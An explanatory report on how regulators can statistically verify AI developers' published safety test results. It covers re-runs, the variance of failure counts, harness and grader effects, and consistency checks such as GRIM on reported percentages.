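# Statistical procedures for verifying safety test results reported by AI developers

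## What developers report and what a regulator can check

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour before release, and they mostly run these tests themselves. They publish the results in a document called a system card or model card, usually as a table of percentages. A regulator who wants to rely on such a table can check it for figures that contradict one another, or rerun the test and compare the results.

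AI models often answer the same question differently on different occasions, so two honest runs of the same test will rarely give exactly the same number. A regulator who re-runs a developer's test therefore needs a rule for deciding when the difference is large enough to "flag" the report, meaning to decide that it has failed verification. The rule should seldom flag an honest report, and statistical methods let the regulator fix the probability of that error in advance. Most of these methods come from general statistics and older regulated fields rather than from research on AI.

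### From test item to published figure

A safety test begins with an evaluation suite, a fixed set of items and the rules for running and grading them. An item is one prompt or task. For example, a suite that tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests might contain 500 prompts that each ask for help with something harmful.

The developer gives the test items to the model through a harness, which consists of the software, prompts, tools and limits with which the model runs. The harness can greatly affect the results. It determines whether the model sees a standing instruction from the developer (a "system prompt") before each item, and whether it has web search, a second attempt, or more than a few minutes to work. It also determines whether the filters that block dangerous questions and answers in the commercial product are on. The output is a few paragraphs of text for a simple prompt,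 or a long record of actions, called a trajectory, for a task that involves tools.

A grader then decides whether each output counts as a failure. The grader can be a person, a program or another AI model, and it works from a rubric. A rubric that treats partial instructions as harmful will produce more failures than one that treats only complete instructions that way. Finally, someone adds up the failures, divides by the number of items and enters the percentage in the table. Suppose a developer counts 15 harmful answers on 500 prompts. The reported result is 3.0%. If 20 of the prompts had crashed and the developer had left them out, the same 15 answers would have given 15/480, or 3.1%. (This developer is invented, as are all the figures about it below.)

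In a test like this one, a low figure is reassuring, but a test run with little effort also tends to give a low figure. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by improving the prompts or giving the model better tools. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025), a voluntary rulebook for developers, requires signatories to put at least as much skill into elicitation as the relevant misusers could. They must also describe how they ran each evaluation, what tasks it contained and how they scored it.

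### Four levels of access

What a regulator can check depends on how much of this path it can see.

A regulator that has only the published table can check only whether its numbers are consistent. It can check whether a percentage is possible given the stated number of items, whether the rows add up to the total, and whether the same test has the same score in different chapters. These checks take almost no effort and sometimes reveal a contradiction without any probability calculation, but they can't detect a made-up table whose numbers are consistent.

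Item-level records are the stored prompts, outputs and grades. A regulator that has them can recount the failures, look for missing or duplicated items, and regrade the outputs with its own grader. In the invented example, it could read the 15 answers the developer marked as harmful and, more usefully, the 485 it marked as safe. The regulator cannot tell from the records whether the outputs came from the model on sale, or whether the developer ran the test only once.

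Query access lets the regulator send prompts to the model and read the answers, typically through an API (an interface through which one program calls another). The regulator or its contractor can then do a re-run, which means running the same test suite on the same model again. The regulator can also try prompts that the developer has never seen. For a faithful re-run, the regulator needs the test items, the harness settings and the rubric as well, and it has to trust that the model behind the API is the one the developer tested.

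A supervised run on the developer's machines removes much of that doubt. The regulator's staff watch the developer load the named model into the original harness and run the suite, or they run it themselves. Hardware may also sign a record of which model ran. The staff can change one setting at a time to find which one produces a gap. This is the most intrusive kind of access and probably the most expensive.

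*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". The levels grade how much confidence an audit deserves, so they do not correspond exactly to levels of access. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks or months with API access, run their own tests and largely accept the company's statements without verifying them. Auditors reproduce a sample of the developer's internal evaluations only at level two and above, to verify that the developer ran them as described. Such an audit takes months and might cost $1 million or more, though Brundage and colleagues consider the estimate very uncertain. In January 2026 they regarded the lowest level as the peak of current practice, which suggests that outsiders were not yet routinely re-running the tests that developers report.

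### What the law provides

Of the regulators discussed here, the European Union's has the most extensive powers to check developers' test results in late 2026. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess whether the provider complies with the Act if the information already gathered is insufficient. Before it asks for access, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider about the provider's internal testing. These powers apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of *Article 92*.

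The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to ask for API access, source code, model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. Both query access and a supervised run are therefore legally available. Providers must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission may also require them to switch off logging of its activity, which makes it harder for a provider to learn which prompts the regulator is using.

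The AI Office gets item-level records separately, in the Model Report that signatories to the Code must send it by the time they put a model on the market, though in some cases they may delay the report by up to 15 business days. The report must contain all evaluation results that bear on the model's systemic risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to show what the test looks like, but they provide very little information about a failure rate. If 3.0% of 500 answers are harmful, five random samples will include at least one harmful answer about 14% of the time; if 5.8% are harmful, about 26% of the time. In both cases, the regulator will most likely see five harmless answers. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it would have to do so to check a percentage seriously.

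Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that providers face fines for giving incomplete or misleading answers to the Office's information requests.

Yet Article 92, the implementing regulation and the Code's provisions on evaluations contain no statistical test and no error rate. The Code comes closest. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations are reproducible, which the European Commission defines as the ability to obtain "consistent" results under the same conditions, but no rule sets how far apart consistent results may be. The glossary lists statistical significance and statistical power as examples of how a developer might show that an evaluation is sound. A developer can also avoid some duties by showing that a new model scores no higher than an older, safe one "within a negligible margin of error", but the Code gives no number for that margin. Other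 publications, such as RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), offer suggestions for good practice.

The American state laws are less relevant to verifying test results. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes California's SB 53 as a law about published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish or face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The only model evaluation standards the guide describes are those in the European Code. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar to SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports (within 72 hours, against California's usual 15 days). Illinois will add audits from 2028. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance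 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer and finds that only the EU legally requires model developers to carry out evaluations.

A regulator that wants to verify a reported percentage has to choose its own test and error rate, and be ready to defend both. In the EU, a provider that faces a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, and its lawyers would presumably ask how the Commission chose its threshold. The Royal Statistical Society (2026) says in *AI regulation needs statistics* that UK regulators may lack the expertise to interpret this kind of evidence and should urgently develop that expertise.

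### One invented case and the terms it needs

In the earlier invented example, the developer reports 15 harmful answers on 500 prompts (3.0%). The regulator obtains query access, re-runs the same prompts and finds 29 harmful answers (5.8%), nearly twice as many. It must then decide whether to flag the report.

The regulator starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption it keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Here, the null hypothesis is that the report describes real runs of the stated model under the stated procedure, and that its results differ from those of the re-run by no more than chance and an agreed tolerance allow. The tolerance, which may be zero, is the largest difference between report and re-run that the regulator agrees in advance to ignore.

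A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Here, with no tolerance, the null hypothesis is that the developer's report is accurate and the regulator has repeated the same procedure. The p-value is then the probability that the re-run would exceed the report by 14 or more harmful answers. If this would happen quite often, the gap is weak evidence against the null hypothesis. If it would almost never happen, chance is a poor explanation for the gap. Calculating the p-value requires an estimate of how much honest runs vary.

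The regulator also chooses a threshold, say 5%, and flags the report if the p-value is at or below it. A flag on an honest report is a false alarm. If the calculation describes chance variation correctly, an honest report has at most a 5% probability of being flagged by one check at the 5% threshold. More checks increase the risk, so the overall false-alarm rate matters most, which is the probability that an honest report receives at least one flag across all the checks.

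Power is the probability that a check flags a report that is wrong by a stated amount. The same check might have high power against a developer who reports 3% when the true rate is 12%, but low power against one who reports 3% when the true rate is 4%. For a given number of prompts, a stricter threshold for flagging reports reduces both false alarms and power.

The share of flagged reports that are actually wrong depends on how common wrong reports are, which the regulator usually does not know. Suppose a regulator checks 210 reports, of which 200 are honest and 10 are badly wrong, using a test with a false-alarm probability of 5% and power of 80% (these numbers are also invented). On average, it will flag 10 of the honest reports and 8 of the wrong ones. More than half of the flagged reports are honest, even though each had a p-value of 5% or less, so a p-value is not the probability that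 the developer is honest.

The regulator should set the threshold, the tolerance and the number of prompts before the re-run, because someone who has already seen the result can choose a threshold that makes the developer pass or fail the check.

### Four explanations for a gap

If the regulator calculates a very small p-value, what that shows about the developer depends on which of four broad explanations accounts for the gap between 15 and 29.

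The gap may be chance. The model happened to give more harmful answers the second time, and a third run might give 20.

The regulator may have unknowingly followed a different procedure from the developer's. For example, the developer may have tested the model with its filters on while the API connects to a version without them, or the regulator's grader may be stricter about partial instructions. Both figures can then be correct for the procedures that produced them.

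Either side may have made an error. The developer's script might have recorded crashed prompts as safe answers, or an employee might have copied the wrong row into the table. The error could equally be in the regulator's re-run, which also relies on software that may have been written in a hurry.

Or the developer may have misreported the result, for instance by running the suite six times and publishing only the lowest count, or by changing the number.

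Statistical tests alone can rule out only chance as the explanation for a discrepancy, and only up to the false-alarm probability that the regulator has accepted. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis as a whole, which includes the assumption that both parties ran the same model in the same way. It therefore can't distinguish a fabricated table from a mistake such as a forgotten filter.

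The regulator needs further access to tell the other explanations apart. If a supervised run in the original harness gives about 3% again, the regulator should suspect a difference in procedure. If it gives about 6%, the regulator should check the developer's records, and regrading the stored outputs may reveal a grading error. To judge whether a wrong figure was deliberate, the regulator needs internal messages, logs of unreported runs and interviews with staff. Even with those, Brundage and colleagues expect audits at their two lower levels to be better at detecting unintentional mistakes than intentional deception. A flag should therefore open an inquiry into the gap, and the regulator should make clear that it is not a finding of dishonesty.

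## How much two honest runs can differ

To calculate a p-value, the regulator has to know how much the results of two honest runs of the same suite tend to differ. That depends on how much the model's answers vary by chance, whether the regulator and developer use the same items, graders and harnesses, and whether the developer changed the model between runs.

### Where the differences come from

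A language model's answers vary from run to run because it chooses each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Almost every re-run has this variation, even if the regulator copies the developer's procedure exactly.

The choice of prompts matters only if the regulator uses different ones from the developer. It might do so because the developer keeps its prompts secret, or because the regulator suspects that the developer trained the model on them. The new prompts may be easier or harder by chance.

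An AI grader may give different verdicts on the same output, and one grader may be consistently more lenient than another. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When No Benchmark Exists* using SimpleAudit, a tool in which one model plays the user, the model under test responds, and a third model grades the conversation. Of the cases their strongest grader rated severe, the smallest grader they tried rated 44% as minor or harmless, and two larger ones did so for about 10%. A regulator who re-ran the test many times with the smallest grader would get the same overly favorable results each time.

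Safety test results can change with harness settings that few readers of a system card would think to ask about. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) show this in *Position* for the system prompt, the template that formats a conversation for the model, and the numerical precision of the model's weights.

That last setting can also change without the regulator's knowledge. A developer may serve a compressed version of its model to save money, or update the model between the report and the re-run. The regulator would then test a slightly different model under the same name.

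Some of these differences are random noise, which varies from run to run and shrinks when the regulator averages more runs. Others are systematic shifts, such as those caused by a lenient grader or a missing system prompt, which push every run in the same direction and do not shrink with averaging. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), if an AI grader grades one system more leniently than another, adding test items does not reduce that error, and only adding graders does.

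### The variance of a failure count

Random noise is the part that statistics can describe most exactly. Suppose a suite has n items, and the model fails item i with probability pᵢ each time it runs. Statisticians measure the spread of a random quantity by its variance, whose square root is the standard deviation. A single item contributes a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If the answers are independent of one another, the variance of the total number of failures X is the sum:

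Var(X) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

A more familiar formula is the binomial one, np(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. It needs only the published percentage, so it is tempting to use. The two formulas are related as follows:

np(1 − p) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ − p)²

The last term measures how much the items differ in difficulty, and it can't be negative. The binomial formula therefore gives the correct variance if all items are equally likely to fail, and too large a variance otherwise. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the extreme case. If a model always succeeds on half the items and never on the other half, every run has the same score, but the binomial formula still gives a variance of n/4.

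The invented developer had 15 harmful answers on 500 prompts. Suppose that 10 prompts produce a harmful answer 90% of the time, 12 do so half the time, and the other 478 never do. The expected count is 9 + 6 = 15. The binomial formula gives a variance of 500 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 14.55, but the true variance is 10 × 0.09 + 12 × 0.25 = 3.9. The gap between two runs has twice the variance of one run, so its standard deviation is about 5.4 answers using the binomial variance and 2.8 using the true variance. The observed gap of 14 answers is 2.6 standard deviations using the binomial variance and 5 using the true variance.

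A regulator that uses the binomial formula here will flag fewer honest developers than it planned to, but it will also miss more wrong reports. The size of both effects depends on how much the failure probability varies between prompts in the suite. If all 500 prompts had a failure probability of 3%, the binomial formula would be exactly right.

Two runs with item-level records are needed to tell which of these cases applies, because neither the published percentage nor a single run shows it. Half the number of items whose outcome changed between the two runs is an unbiased estimate of the variance of one run's count. In the example, about 8 prompts would change, which gives a variance of about 4.

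Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this difference by giving 16 models 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, the binomial interval for the score on these problems was therefore about twice as wide as it should have been. The temperature setting was low, which makes answers more repeatable. Results on programming problems also may not carry over to requests for dangerous help, so a regulator should repeat the measurement on the suite it wants to check.

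Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but the regulator controls only how many runs it makes itself. If V is the variance of one run's count, and the developer averaged D runs while the regulator averages R, the variance of the gap between their averages is V(1/D + 1/R). With V = 3.9 and one run on each side, the standard deviation of the gap is 2.8 answers. If the regulator makes 20 runs and the developer made only one, it falls to 2.0, and further runs by the regulator will barely lower it. With 20 runs on each side, it is about 0.6.

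When the noise is this small, even small shifts matter. Suppose the API version of the model gives 2.5 more harmful answers per run than the developer's internal version, for some harmless technical reason. That is half a percentage point, but it is four times the standard deviation of the gap between the two versions' results. A regulator who allowed only for noise would flag this honest developer almost every time, and more runs would make a false alarm even more likely.

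### These items or all similar items

The binomial variance, np(1 − p), is again correct for each count if the developer and the regulator each draw their own prompts at random from the same large pool and run each prompt once, because the number of difficult prompts then also varies by chance.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST as AI 800-3, names the two quantities. "Benchmark accuracy" is a model's performance on the items in the suite, and "generalized accuracy" is its performance on all the items that could have been in it. The paper compares methods for estimating both on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the usual interval around a simple average is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models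 can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

The average score alone is not enough to predict how much repeated runs will differ. In the same summary, a set of models averaged about 83% on both questions about simple tables and questions about formal logic. The models were more consistent on each individual table question, so scores on the logic questions would vary more between runs.

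Verification usually concerns performance on the developer's own items, since that is what the developer reported. A report can be accurate about its 500 prompts and still be a poor guide to whether the model is safe in general, which depends on the wider population of prompts. A regulator that writes new prompts needs the wider interval even if it runs each prompt many times. In the programming study, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model. The regulator must also consider whether its prompts are of a harder kind than the developer's, because the formula doesn't cover that shift.

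### Variation in repeated tests

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports the most repeat runs of any of these studies. It covers 23 runs of LiveMCPBench, a 95-task test of how well models use software tools, all with the same model and settings. The score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, two such runs would differ by more than 15 points about one time in twenty.

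The model accounts for only part of this variation. On each run, an AI grader wrote new marking criteria for every task and applied them, so the same work could pass on one run and fail on another. Regrading the same stored outputs several times would have separated the grader's variation from the model's, but Vaghasiya and colleagues did not do this.

The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 4.7 points for this test. If the outcomes are independent, the true figure should be lower because tasks differ in difficulty, yet the measured one is higher. This could be chance, as 23 runs would show a spread this large about 15% of the time even if 4.7 were correct. It could also mean that something, such as a slow server, affected many tasks at once on some runs, in which case the binomial formula does not give a safe upper limit.

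SimpleAudit is closer to a safety test. Gautam and colleagues ran eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios ten times for each combination of models, and scored the results from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, a single run differed from the ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. The 0.9 understates the error, because the nine runs were among the ten that made up the reference. A regulator who averaged nine independent runs should expect about a third of the error of a single run, or roughly 3 points.

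Changes to the harness can produce far larger gaps than these. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 10 models. On one benchmark, the harness limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The model still scored 0.3%, because the grading script matched a few letters in the error messages to the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. A developer could have honestly reported the 0.3% as evidence that its model knew little about security, and a regulator who copied the harness would have got the same result.

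In another benchmark, the paper described random sampling, but the released code in effect made the model choose the most likely word each time. One model's score differed by 40 points between the two methods. A third benchmark's rules excluded unreadable answers from the denominator, so a model that gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, scored 100% instead of 0.2%.

These are the worst cases, and many choices mattered much less. For example, changing the rule for finding the answer in the text made a median difference of 1.3 points among the models it affected. But a regulator can't know in advance whether a choice will have a large or small effect. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of the eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone.

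### A large gap without a false report

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published two official scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games that a model must learn by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, but the difference shows how much a harness can affect a score.

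The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The two headline scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but a large gap remains when the setting is the same. At "max", the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter, and at "high" it scored 54.8% and 99.9%.

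An earlier OpenAI model showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI and ARC Prize have reasonable aims that lead to different scores. OpenAI argues that these settings match its own products, while ARC Prize wants a common harness so that it can compare companies on equal terms.

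OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra reports a score of 99.9%. A regulator who re-ran the test with the Standard harness would find a gap of about 37 points and a tiny p-value, even though nobody had misreported anything. Journalists made a similar mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

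### What a report must specify

The null hypothesis refers to "the stated model under the stated procedure", so it has no clear meaning until the developer states both. The table lists what the regulator needs for each source of variation. It is based on the disclosures that Berriche et al. and Gautam et al. recommend, with additions for verification.

| Source of variation | Do more runs remove it? | What the report should state |
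|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Yes, if both sides make more runs | Temperature and other sampling settings, number of runs, how the developer combined them |
| Choice of items | No, but more items reduce it | The exact items, and any the developer left out |
| Grader | Only the random part | Grader's identity and version, its instructions, the rubric, the treatment of unreadable answers |
| Harness | No | The code, prompts, tools, limits and filters |
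| Served model | No | Exact model identifier, dates of the runs, number format, whether the tested version is still available |

Code is better than a description if the developer can supply it, because the description may not match the code. Stored outputs are also useful because they let the regulator change the grading rule without rerunning the model. Few developers have an established format to follow when supplying this material. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

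If the developer leaves out a setting, the regulator should ask for it before the re-run. Otherwise the regulator has to guess, and a flag may only show that the guess was wrong.

### Setting a tolerance from pilot runs

Even with a complete specification, small shifts in the results may remain, for instance because the API runs on different hardware from the developer's test machines. The tolerance covers these shifts. The p-value calculation accounts for random noise, so a regulator who also widened the tolerance to cover it would be allowing for it twice.

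A pilot can measure both. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the regulator chooses an older model whose results nobody disputes. The developer runs the 500 prompts five times on its own machines while the regulator watches, and the regulator runs them five times through the API. The averages are 15.2 and 17.6 harmful answers, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2 on each side. The estimated shift is 2.4 answers, with a standard error of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3. The true shift could therefore plausibly be as large as roughly 5 answers, or one percentage point, so the regulator sets the tolerance at one point. When it later finds 29 harmful answers where the developer reported 15, it ignores 5 of the 14 extra answers and tests whether chance could explain the other 9.

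Small pilots give unreliable estimates of how much runs vary. If run totals are roughly normal, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 2.4 times the one measured in five runs, but only 1.3 times the one measured in 23 (upper 95% limits). Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs, which can work because they use the result for every item, not only the totals. But their method assumes independent answers and would miss a disturbance that affects a whole run. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) reports pilot estimates of correlation ranging from 0 to 0.61 for a measure that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. Intervals that should have contained the target score 95% of the time did so only 85% or 76% of the time, depending on the design, although the noisy pilots may not be the only cause.

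The older model may also be a poor guide to the new one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes 29,923 results from 54 models and 13 harnesses, and includes a separate term for how well a particular model suits a particular harness. If that effect is large, the regulator needs at least a few pilot runs on the new model.

A generous tolerance can protect dishonest developers. A developer who knows that the regulator will ignore a difference of one percentage point can report 3% when the true rate is 4%, and this check will probably not catch it. The problem would get worse if developers negotiated a larger tolerance. Setting the tolerance to zero would be a poor solution, because the regulator would then flag honest developers for harmless shifts whenever it had enough runs to detect them.

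It is better to reduce the shifts themselves by supervising a run with the original harness and grader, which leaves only small shifts for the tolerance to cover. The regulator should also decide beforehand how large an understatement would change its view of the model's safety. If an understatement of one point would matter but the pilot shows that a tolerance of three points is needed, the re-run can't verify the figure well enough, and the regulator should ask for closer access or a more stable suite.

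## Inconsistency within a developer's report

A developer's report is inconsistent if some of its figures conflict and a regulator can find the conflict without running the model. The regulator can check for this before re-running any tests.

Some conflicts are contradictions, which means that no genuine data could produce the figures under the stated procedure. For example, a test with 500 prompts can't produce a harmful-answer rate of 3.1%, because that would be 15.5 harmful answers. Other conflicts are improbabilities, which genuine data would rarely produce. Ten runs with almost identical counts of harmful answers might be an example, if the model's answers vary a lot.

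If the regulator has understood the procedure correctly, an accurate report never contains a contradiction, so checking for contradictions does not raise the false-alarm rate. Accurate reports do occasionally contain improbable results, so the regulator has to calculate how often this happens and count each check for such results towards its overall false-alarm rate.

### Can this percentage arise from this number of items?

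The simplest check for contradictions is a test from psychology called GRIM (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Brown and Heathers published in 2017. It relies on the fact that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. *GRIM*, the guide to a software package called scrutiny that implements the test, also covers percentages, which are limited in the same way.

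To check a reported percentage, the regulator multiplies it by the number of items, takes the whole numbers on either side of the result, and converts each back into a percentage. For example, 3.1% of 500 prompts is 15.5. The whole numbers on either side are 15 and 16, which give 3.0% and 3.2%. Neither matches the reported figure, so 3.1% is impossible for a test of 500 prompts.

The invented developer from earlier could have reported this figure without dishonesty by leaving its 20 crashed prompts out of the calculation (15 out of 480 is 3.1%) but still giving 500 as the number of items.

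The test works best on small suites. With 41 items, only about 4% of all percentages with one decimal place are possible, so a wrong figure chosen at random has about a 4% chance of passing. With 500 items, the chance is about 50%. With 1,000 or more, every such percentage is possible and the test is useless. If the developer rounds to whole percentages, the test becomes useless at 100 items.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 71 psychology papers, and about half contained at least one impossible average. Fraud is unlikely to explain all of these cases, so a regulator should expect many of the contradictions it finds to come from typing errors or unreported exclusions.

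### The FrontierMath scores

A regulator can also get a contradiction by assuming the wrong number of items. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) states that the set has had 43 problems since a correction in June 2026. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. A regulator who applied GRIM with 43 items would conclude that this score was impossible, because 42 out of 43 is 97.67%, which rounds to 97.7%, and 41 out of 43 is 95.3%.

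Cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding would turn 97.67% into 97.6%, but it would not explain the scores of 83.0%, 87.8%, 87.8% and 73.2% that OpenAI's table gives for four other models. None of these scores is possible with 43 problems, whether rounded or cut off.

A better explanation is that OpenAI very probably used 41 problems, although it does not state the number. According to Epoch AI's page, two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch AI's own scores use only the 41 private ones unless it states otherwise. The scores of 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2% match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41. No other number of problems below 82 can produce all three scores in a single run with ordinary rounding.

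The remaining score, 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, still does not fit, since 34 out of 41 is 82.9%. Averaging could explain it only if there were at least 20 runs. Perhaps someone rounded 82.9% to 83% and a spreadsheet later added the zero, but the table alone can't confirm this.

The null hypothesis therefore has to include the number of items the developer actually scored, the number of runs it averaged and its rounding rule. If the developer does not state these, the regulator should ask. If it gets no answer, it should try every reasonable combination and flag the report only if none could produce the reported score. This protects honest developers but makes the test less powerful, because a wrong score is more likely to match a possible one when there are more of them. For example, a single run on 41 problems has 42 possible scores, while an average of ten runs has 411.

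### Several scores from the same data

Developers often publish several scores that depend on the same few counts. Suppose a developer tests a filter that should block dangerous requests and let harmless ones through. The developer might report the share of dangerous requests that the filter blocks (sensitivity), the share of harmless requests it lets through (specificity), and the share of all requests it handles correctly (accuracy). Each score may be possible by itself even though no single set of counts could produce all of them.

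*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) describes a method for checking whether a developer's reported scores could all come from the same test results. It requires the scores, their rounding uncertainty, and the numbers of dangerous and harmless requests in the test. A reported 0.945, for example, could stand for any value from 0.9445 to 0.9455, or from 0.944 to 0.946 if the developer may have cut off digits. The method tries every possible number of correctly classified dangerous requests and works out which numbers of correctly classified harmless requests would fit each score. If no combination fits all the scores, they are inconsistent. The method is fast enough for millions of items and supports 20 common scores.

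*mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023), which presents free software for these tests, gives an example with 100 items of one kind and 1,000 of the other. These could be dangerous and harmless requests screened by a filter. The reported sensitivity is 0.81, so the filter blocked 81 dangerous requests and missed 19. The reported F1 score is 0.4894. F1 is twice the number of correctly blocked requests, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the missed dangerous requests and the wrongly blocked harmless ones. Here it is 162/(162 + 19 + wrongly blocked requests), which equals 0.4894 only if the filter wrongly blocked 150 harmless requests. The accuracy must then be (81 + 850)/1,100, or 0.8464. If a developer reported 0.8474, there would be a mistake somewhere in the report.

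In a real case from medical research, several teams reported nearly perfect predictions of premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, using a dataset with 38 premature births and 262 others. One paper reported a sensitivity of 0.9139, a specificity of 0.9733 and an accuracy of 0.9447. Accuracy is the average of the other two scores, weighted by the number of cases of each kind, so with 38 and 262 cases it should have been about 0.966. The paper mentioned adding artificial cases to bring the number of premature births to 244, but did not make clear whether the testing also included them. With 244 and 262 cases, the accuracy would be 0.9447, as reported.

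The published scores were averages over five parts of the dataset, so Fazekas and Kovács had to check all 918 ways of dividing the original cases into five parts, and none matched the scores. The artificial cases closely resembled real ones used to train the system, which probably made the results look far too good. An earlier team had reached the same conclusion about 11 papers by rebuilding all the systems they described. For a safety filter, the same arithmetic could show that the developer used a different mix of dangerous and harmless prompts from the one it described.

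How the developer averages its scores also matters. Suppose that 50 of the invented developer's 500 prompts concern weapons, with 5 harmful answers, and 450 concern fraud, with 10. Counting the prompts together gives 15/500, or 3.0%. Averaging the two category rates, 10% and 2.2%, gives 6.1%. Both are reasonable summaries, but a regulator who assumed the wrong one would wrongly find a contradiction. Fazekas and Kovács have a separate test for averaged scores, because the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to search. It uses integer programming, a method for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of conditions, but it supports only four scores. If the developer doesn't state how it averaged, they recommend running both tests.

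A contradiction found by Fazekas and Kovács's tests proves that either the scores or the assumptions about the procedure are wrong, but it doesn't show which. The tests have no false positives, as they emphasise, only in this narrow sense. They applied the tests to seven highly cited papers on skin cancer images and found contradictions in five. In three of these, a few scores failed, perhaps because of typing errors. Another paper used an unusual weighting that made sensitivity equal to accuracy. Its scores were consistent under that definition, but readers would naturally have misunderstood them.

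### Totals, categories and other tables

If a report gives results by category, they should add up to the total. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on an earlier version of Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% on the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. That is 7 and 11 problems, or 18 out of 48 (37.5%), which agrees with the article's rounded total of 38%.

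When the category figures don't add up to the total, the regulator should first check whether the categories overlap, since a prompt about hacking a bank could count as both cybercrime and fraud. It should also check whether every figure comes from the same run. OpenAI's table for Astra gives the highest score at any reasoning-effort setting. If a developer chose the highest score separately for each category and for the total, the categories could add up to more than the total without any error.

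When a model is run more than once, the scores from each run also limit how many different problems it can have solved in total. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article about an earlier set of runs, reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs and eight different problems across both. With six in each run, the total had to be between 6 and 12.

The same result may also appear in several places. OpenAI's announcement gives Astra's FrontierMath score as 98% in the text and 97.6% in the table, which agree after rounding. Comparing different documents is harder. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. Where more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Such differences are therefore too common to be evidence of misreporting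 by themselves.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives some likely reasons why OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores once differed from Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing power, or a set of 180 problems instead of the 290 Epoch AI used. Scores can also change over time. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its grader for one problem and regraded the stored answers, so an older table and a newer one could differ even if both were reported honestly. Two tables contradict each other only if they give different scores for the same model, suite version and procedure.

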